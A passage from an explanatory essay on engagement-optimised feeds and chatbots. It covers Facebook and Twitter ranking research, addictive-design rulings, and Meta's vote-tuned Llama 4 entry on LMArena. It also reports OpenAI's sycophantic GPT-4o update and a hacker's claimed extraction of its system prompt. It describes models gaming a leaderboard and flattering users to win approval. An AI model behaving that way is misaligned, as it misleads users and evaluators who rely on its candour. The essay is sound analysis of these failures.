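Publishers and political parties had meanwhile noticed that the new formula favoured divisive and negative posts. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties told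 Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works". A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

These parties and publishers competed for space in the feed. A party that stayed polite would have lost readers to one that did not, much as, in the invented contest, an AI that put all its effort into service lost to one that added some charm. However, the parties' figures are their own estimates, and BuzzFeed's business depended on traffic from Facebook. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before the company existed.

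Facebook's staff proposed corrections, and the company adopted some. One part of the ranking formula boosted posts that people were likely to pass on through long chains of resharing. Facebook weakened this boost for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. When the responsible team proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it noticeably reduced interactions. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

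Facebook also cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, its researchers had found by 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and users didn't like seeing the emoji on their own posts. A short blog post, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, adds that engagement did not fall after the change. If that is right, competition had never forced Facebook to reward anger in this way. The correction was only partial. Even if every emoji reaction to the political post in the example were angry, the post would still score 2.45 and beat the holiday photo, because its comments would count in full.

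### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Facebook could see what people did but not whether they were glad to have done it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to hosting a party where a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. A well-meaning host who always refills it will sometimes make things worse.

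In their mathematical model, the user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to go on. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and the researchers treat its interests as the user's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues use *p* for the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, and call it the "moreishness" of the content.

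After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. Until it loses interest, an item is worth *v* to it on average and costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. Afterwards, the items are worth nothing and still cost *W*, but the user can't leave until one of them fails to grip the impulsive self. The interested phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and the stuck phase *p*/(1 − *p*). So

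average number of items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. With invented values of 2 for *v* and 1 for *W*, the model gives these results:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
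| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only how long people stay will rate the second feed and the last as equally good, since a user views ten items on both. If it makes the last feed even slightly more moreish, the user quits and her viewing drops from ten items to none. Until then, every change had looked like an improvement to the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

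Gripping content can also be better. Suppose each item's value rises by 0.8 × *p* as the feed becomes more moreish. At *p* = 1/2, the user would view six items and gain 6, compared with 5 from the original feed. As *p* rises further, she views more but benefits less, and her benefit reaches zero at a *p* of about 0.9. Banning everything moreish would therefore deprive her of some benefit too.

The platform in this model wants its users to be happy and has no competitors, so neither greed nor competition explains its mistake. If a second platform offered the original feed, the reflective self would choose it over the most moreish one because its value is 5 rather than 0. Competition would then protect the user, consistent with the theorem. But this depends on the reflective self making the choice and knowing from experience what a visit to each platform is worth. If a notification can get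 the impulsive self to open an app, the platform that is better at prompting those visits has the advantage.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a reverse-chronological feed would have shown. Each participant then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about them, including how angry the author was, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

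The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. A positive number means the ranked feed had more of what was measured.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors of political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
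| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks tweets by engagement. But this ranking gave people political tweets they wanted less, although they slightly preferred its choices for tweets in general. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed that happy users come back. Instead, it made readers feel more of every emotion the researchers asked about.

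They also tested a feed that ranked the same twenty or so tweets by what each person had said they wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier than those in Twitter's feed. But it was less partisan mostly because it left out tweets from the other side, and it contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as Twitter's did. Many people apparently want to see their opponents insulted. If they would judge differently after learning more and thinking it over, asking them about one tweet at a time won't reveal that.

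The audit captured only one moment for each user, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. It also can't fully separate the effect of ranking from people's own choices, because a ranked feed influences which accounts they follow. This influence would probably make the two feeds more alike, so the true effect of ranking may be larger than the audit found.

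### Users who would rather the platform didn't exist

People who know a platform is bad for them may still be unable to leave it without losing touch with their friends. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with college students whose answers had real consequences. Economists usually measure what a product is worth to people by how much they would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By this measure, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. The result turned negative when the researchers included the harm the platforms do to people who don't use them.

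In an invented example, a student would have to be paid $50 to close her account alone, because she would miss the jokes and invitations, but she would pay $20 for everyone at her college to close theirs. The ordinary measure would count that $50 as a benefit to her. But she is $20 worse off than if the platform didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which a platform's active users would prefer it not to exist.

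This problem is different from manipulation, because the student isn't deceived and her decision to stay is reasonable given what everyone else is doing. A rival with a healthier feed can't win her over by offering a better service, because her friends aren't there. The proof that competition serves users assumes that rivals can win users over that way.

The finding concerns students at an age when being left out may be especially painful, so extending it to all users would require more evidence. It does fit older experiments, cited by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy than before, and some seemed happier.

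### Did rivals make feeds worse?

None of these studies compared a market with strong rivalry to one without it, so the case against rivalry rests on what companies copied from each other and what they feared.

Short video is the clearest apparent case of platforms copying a competitor. Dittmer (2026) argues in an opinion article, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, that TikTok led social media's move away from people's real-world connections, and that many of the leading platforms share the same harmful design. Instagram launched its short-video format, Reels, in 2020, after TikTok had become popular, and YouTube launched Shorts soon afterwards. The timing makes imitation likely, but competitors also copy improvements, and people may have good reasons for liking short videos. Showing that the copying hurt users would require evidence that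 they were worse off with three such feeds to choose from than with one.

The documents at least show that companies tracked how well they kept users. Facebook changed its feed in 2018 partly because it feared losing people. A Meta document that lawyers later showed a jury recorded that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram required users to be at least 13.

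Fear of losing users pushed Facebook both toward and away from serving people better. In 2018 it accepted a drop in viewing time, partly because it expected people to leave if passive video made them feel bad. Defenders of competition would predict this choice, and it helped daily user numbers. Two years later, concern about engagement stopped Zuckerberg from extending a correction that his staff recommended. Facebook may have acted differently because a fall in daily users shows up quickly, while the damage from a nastier political debate is harder to measure, since it is spread over a whole country, including people who never use Facebook.

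A company acting alone may also be unable to protect its users. If Instagram turned off autoplay and its users switched to TikTok instead of going to sleep, Instagram would lose revenue and its users would sleep no more than before. The leaked documents don't show how often this happens. If it is common, only a rule that applies to all the platforms will help.

### Feeds that changed what people saw but not what they thought

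A feed can show people angrier posts without changing their opinions for long. In an experiment on the Facebook and Instagram ranking algorithms, published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on how much people disliked the other political side between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. In a companion study, they found that reshared posts spread political news but didn't detectably affect people's beliefs or opinions.

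Later research has also weakened the common suspicion that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political videos. In studies cited by Milli and colleagues, viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other websites, which suggests that many of them were looking for such videos.

These results count against the idea that ranking easily reshapes political attitudes. They are weaker evidence about whether it wastes people's time or makes them miserable, since people can regret the time they spent without changing their vote. As Milli and colleagues note, the Facebook and Instagram experiment also couldn't measure what happens when ranking changes what people write. If Polish parties have already turned negative to suit Facebook's formula, a volunteer who switches to a chronological feed will still see their negative posts, so the change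 affects both groups in the experiment.

### Courts and regulators

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for designing their platforms to addict young users. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said features such as autoplay and recommendations contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first to treat social media apps as defective products. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and Meta is to pay 70%.

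Meta argued that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app, according to The News International's *'Addictive by design'*. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. Meta and Google had said they would appeal the verdict, and in June a judge rejected their requests to overturn it (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The case is a test for thousands of similar lawsuits, but it concerns one person's history. The jury's finding that design harmed her doesn't show how often this happens to other users, or whether a company without competitors would have designed its apps differently.

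The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective steps against them. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the act, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommendations. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Computer Weekly, *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*).

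On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta, which Erkul Dayanç (2026) reported in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*. The Commission said Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* adds that the Commission faulted Meta for overlooking how optimising Reels and Stories could lead to excessive use.

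In November the Commission objected that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, 2026). In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) expects this preliminary finding to matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

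These European findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It is also asking TikTok and Meta for much the same changes, so each would be less likely to lose users to the other by complying. None of this pressure came from users leaving for a platform that treated them better.

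### From feeds to chatbots

Chatbot companies face the same measurement problem. A long conversation may mean that the user is learning something or that she can't bring herself to stop, and an A/B test on session length will favour both. Some companion apps already use tactics to delay a user's goodbye.

A feed can only choose from what people have posted, so it depends on someone, such as a political party, discovering that insults get more comments. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a host who can bioengineer chips so that guests eat as many as possible, and they think platforms come close to this by selecting from a vast amount of content. A chatbot comes closer because it writes every reply for one person and can adjust the next one to how that person responded.

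This also makes a chatbot harder to audit. Milli and colleagues could compare the tweets Twitter selected with a chronological feed, which already existed. A conversation has no such neutral version, so researchers have to build a second chatbot that behaves differently and test which people prefer and which helps them more.

In other respects, competition should work better for chatbots. People mostly talk to them alone, so a user who finds a more honest one can switch without persuading her friends to switch too, and the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found should be weaker. She can also tell a chatbot to be brief or to stop praising her, whereas platforms rarely learn what their users would say they want. And a chatbot company that charges a flat subscription loses money on an extra hour of conversation because it has to pay for the computing, while a feed with advertising makes money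 from an extra hour of use. The company would lose this reason not to prolong conversations if it started selling advertisements, or if it found that the people who talk longest are the ones who renew.

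## Chatbots ranked by public vote: the Llama 4 case

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the website Chatbot Arena in 2023. It asks people directly which of two AI models they prefer, whereas social media companies infer what people want from what they click. AI companies compete for people's votes on the site. The project later became a company called LMArena, now Arena.

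A visitor types any question, and two models answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". She can continue the conversation with both before voting for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after she votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that voters can't reward a model for its reputation when they don't know which model it is. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes a protection that defenders of competition rely on. A visitor who later learns that a model misled her can't hold that against it in future votes, because she won't recognize it.

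People also vote early in the conversation and give up nothing by voting. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 243,329 conversations up to January 2024, averaging 1.3 turns each, so most votes followed a single answer.

### From votes to a ranking

Counting wins would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a score and predicts each contest from the difference between two scores. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, a model that leads its opponent by *d* points has this chance of winning:

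chance of winning = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Suppose model A has 1400 points and model B has 1300. With a lead of 100 points, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%, of the contests that don't end in a tie.

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In practice, a computer works backwards from the votes to find the scores that make them most probable. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched against each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should be 200 points ahead of C and beat it 76% of the time.

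The formula doesn't account for whether an answer was correct. Chiang and colleagues found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is reassuring about the early data, but that agreement may weaken once companies start building models to win the votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models for anyone to download, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena. That score ranked it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

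The version that people could download was a different model from the one on LMArena's leaderboard. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that many people noticed Llama 4 behaving very differently outside LMArena, even when they used the instructions Meta recommended. The downloaded model lacked the leaderboard model's expressive, emoji-filled style.

LMArena responded within days in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April. It released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests for public review and promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking. It also said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was updating its policies to prevent similar confusion.

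In the published contests, the experimental model consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A reader commenting on the blog thezvi complained that it was hard to find an answer that didn't open by praising the question. By 12 April the downloadable version was also on the leaderboard, in 32nd place. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* noted that it ranked behind older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

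Meta told the press that it was experimenting with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Despite its title, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta hadn't said that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, and attributed the uneven quality people saw to services that were still setting the models up.

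A high rank was valuable because, as Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Voters lost little, since they got two free answers and may have enjoyed Maverick's. People who chose Maverick because of its rank lost more, since they received a different version from the one voters had ranked.

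The episode is firm evidence that the ranked model differed from the released one. It is much weaker evidence that voters preferred answers that were bad for them, because nobody measured whether the experimental model's answers were less useful than those of the models it beat.

The case also gives some support to those who trust reputation to protect users, since outsiders found the discrepancy in a few days and Meta was embarrassed. But they found it by comparing two versions, and there would have been no discrepancy if Meta had released the one tuned for votes. A rule that the ranked model must match the released one stops companies from switching models, but it also gives them a reason to release a model tuned for votes to everyone.

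### Subtracting style from the score

The operators already knew that presentation affected votes. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, had introduced "style control" in *Does style matter?* (August 2024). This method adds four measurements of each answer to the Bradley-Terry calculation: its length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages in it. The calculation estimates how much each of these contributes to winning, then gives each model the score it would have if the competing answers had been alike in these respects. In the invented contest between service and charm, this would mean estimating the effect of a few visible kinds of charm and removing it from the score.

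LMSYS divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, and the largest of the three formatting coefficients was 0.031, for lists. If the length coefficient is per standard deviation, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer on this measure would win about 56% of the time against an equally good opponent.

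Many ranks changed as a result. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In April 2025 the experimental Maverick fell from 2nd to 5th. Length and formatting therefore explain part of its success, but it still ranked well above the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

Tone might explain some of the rest. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also controlled for the number of emojis and the tone of each answer, which another AI model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point lead would win. With these controls, the experimental Maverick dropped in rank.

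The 64% probably overstates the effect of a cheerful tone, because cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. After adjusting for both, the full calculation gave a very positive tone a coefficient of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis had almost no effect, so Maverick's emojis may have done little to help it win, even if they annoyed its critics.

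Both corrections can err in either direction. A model that explains its reasoning step by step will write longer answers, which may also be better. LMSYS acknowledges that style control could then take away credit the model had earned.

The effects that the corrections leave in the score are more serious for anyone worried about manipulation. LMArena instructed the model that classified tone to ignore the visitor's messages, so it can detect gushing but not whether the praise was deserved. It also classifies a calm answer that agrees with a visitor's mistake as neutral.

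The two controls also don't correct for confident mistakes. In LMArena's example of a neutral answer, a visitor asks for a ten-word sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the one before. The answer is a nine-word sentence beginning "I see a big cat", with a claim that it follows the criteria. Anyone can catch this error by counting letters, but a visitor who asks about a drug or a tax rule may have no similar way to check the answer. To separate the effect of flattery from other differences between models, researchers would need experiments in which people choose between flattering and neutral versions of a chatbot.

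### Private tests and the best of many versions

Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They analysed about two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclosed this.

The researchers found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions on the site at once and could choose which result to publish. They asked anonymous models who had made them, and identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They acknowledge that this method is imperfect, since models can be wrong about their origins.

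Testing many versions raises a company's score for two reasons, and distinguishing them makes the dispute that followed easier to judge.

One is luck, because every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. If a company enters ten equally good versions and each estimate is typically off by 10 points, the top scorer will on average look 15 points better than it is. With fifty versions, it will look 22 points better. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of chance by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

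LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that the margins of error for those two scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, and that new votes soon remove any points gained by luck. It estimates that gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena objects that these results depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose themselves, and its argument about luck is the stronger one.

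The other reason is that the versions actually differ in how well they win votes. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models in between, although these margins of error overlapped too. More votes won't remove a real difference. LMArena considers it good that testing finds such differences, because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is true to the extent that votes reflect what benefits people, but to the extent that they reflect charm, the same process selects the most charming version, and additional votes confirm that choice.

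LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, to reduce the effect of a version scoring high by luck. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three. This would also slow down companies' search for whatever voters like, though neither proposal would change voters' preferences.

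### Learning from the voters

Companies also receive the questions visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of contests and that the paper had counted only 8.8%. The figures differ mainly because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the other downloadable models brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

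LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. More visitors therefore use a model that does well, and its maker learns more about what they ask. What the maker learns stays useful for a while, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of material, varying the share that came from the Arena. They then gave each copy two tests. In the first, another AI model compared the copy's answers to 500 difficult Arena questions with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The second was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, where each question has a correct answer.

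| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on Arena questions | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled while its exam results slipped a little. This comes close to comparing pleasing voters with being right, but LMArena correctly objects that an AI judged the answers, not human voters. The data may also have taught the model to do things that visitors need but an exam in academic subjects doesn't cover.

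*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from this research that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. The point about long tasks is hard to dispute, since most votes come after a single answer. The claim about persuasiveness goes further than the evidence, because nobody has shown how much of a high score would remain if voters could check everything they read.

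Competition for first place was intense. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model regained first place a day later. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that Google could have done this without several versions in testing. A company with no competitors would have had less reason to enter 27 versions of a model, though it might still have trained its models on what users liked.

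### The leaderboard as a business

The Arena has since become a valuable company. It raised $100 million in May 2025, the month after the Llama 4 episode, as CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reports. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million, and LMArena (2026) claimed more than five million monthly users. By October it had raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

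Arena makes its money by selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. By its own account, annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. It therefore depends on customers whose models it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that it has favoured anyone. LMArena said that OpenAI, Google and xAI used its evaluations to improve their models, including for "user preferences". The public's votes now help shape the models as well as rank them, so if charm sways voters, it can also affect products used by people who have never visited the site.

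Arena has added a ranking for what it calls alignment, which takes account of whether models act without authorisation, attribute statements to sources that never made them, or claim to have finished tasks they haven't. A visitor may vote for an answer without noticing any of these faults. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models lead and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth.

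## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the users who fought to keep the model

In April 2025, the same month as the Llama 4 episode, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained the model on approval from its own customers, rather than votes on an outside website like Chatbot Arena, and then used more customer approval to decide whether to release it. In August, OpenAI replaced the underlying model, GPT-4o, and thousands of users protested until the company brought it back.

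### A reward for pleasing people

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated its personality every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how. The company first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI rates them with reward signals, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior), and whether users like it.

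The April update added a reward signal built from users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how the reward signals were weighted.

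In an invented example of how harmless changes can add up in this way, a user asks whether to put her savings into a café. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The model's reward is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight on thumbs-up | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
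| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Suppose two changes each move a quarter of the weight from the primary signal to approval. Engineers who test either change alone will find that the candid answer still scores well above the flattering one. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery in every similar conversation.

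In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who asks for advice about opening a café clicks thumbs-up within seconds of reading the answer, long before she has opened the café and can tell whether the advice was good.

The model's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing this prompt. By his account, it included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI began its repairs by changing the system prompt, but it hasn't said that the old wording caused the problem.

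### Released despite the testers' doubts

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and then A/B tested these on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

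This is close to the selection process described earlier, in which a developer shows users many versions of a model and keeps the one they like best. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The company had trained the model on much the same kind of approval, so if users rated flattery highly in training, they would do so again in the tests.

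OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it called a "vibe check". Some said this model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but they agree that testers had doubts and that the company gave more weight to users' approval.

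OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release process had no test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI decided to launch because the users who tried the model had liked it, and it had no other measurement to weigh against their approval. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious behaviour, including fuelling anger, validating doubts and urging people to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

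Public complaint corrected the fault in less than a week, which defenders of competition can cite, but HH's flattery was so crude that people made jokes about it. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was milder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it had improved the model's maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

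### New conditions for a release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

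The blocking rule directly addresses what went wrong in April, provided managers use it when a popular version is ready. The promised change to training is less reassuring. OpenAI said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, which should penalise flattery that people tire of, but a user who grows attached to a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied with it for years.

Outsiders found improvements in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It gave advice suited to a particular condition, but it couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found it significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Because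 these tests covered people in distress, they provide less evidence about whether the model flattered users in other situations, such as by praising a mediocre business plan.

### How far competition was the cause

OpenAI didn't mention a rival in either of its explanations, but it did care about growth. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

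OpenAI says it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company does track return visits, which it takes as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are a better measure than hours, since someone who gets a good answer in one minute may well come back the next day. But they don't show whether people return because the model is useful or because it is charming, and if the four employees are right, HH also raised daily returns.

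A company without competitors might have tracked the same numbers. OpenAI needed billions of dollars from investors and had to justify its valuation by getting more people to use and pay for ChatGPT. Liesl Yearsley described the same pressure from capital markets at her own company years earlier. The April release is therefore good evidence that pursuing growth can lead a company to choose a flattering model, but weak evidence that competition was the cause.

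The evidence about rivalry comes from October, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by year's end. If the employees described his message correctly, a senior executive was treating the reception of a safer model as a competitive problem. The Times account doesn't establish that OpenAI made the model more flattering as a result.

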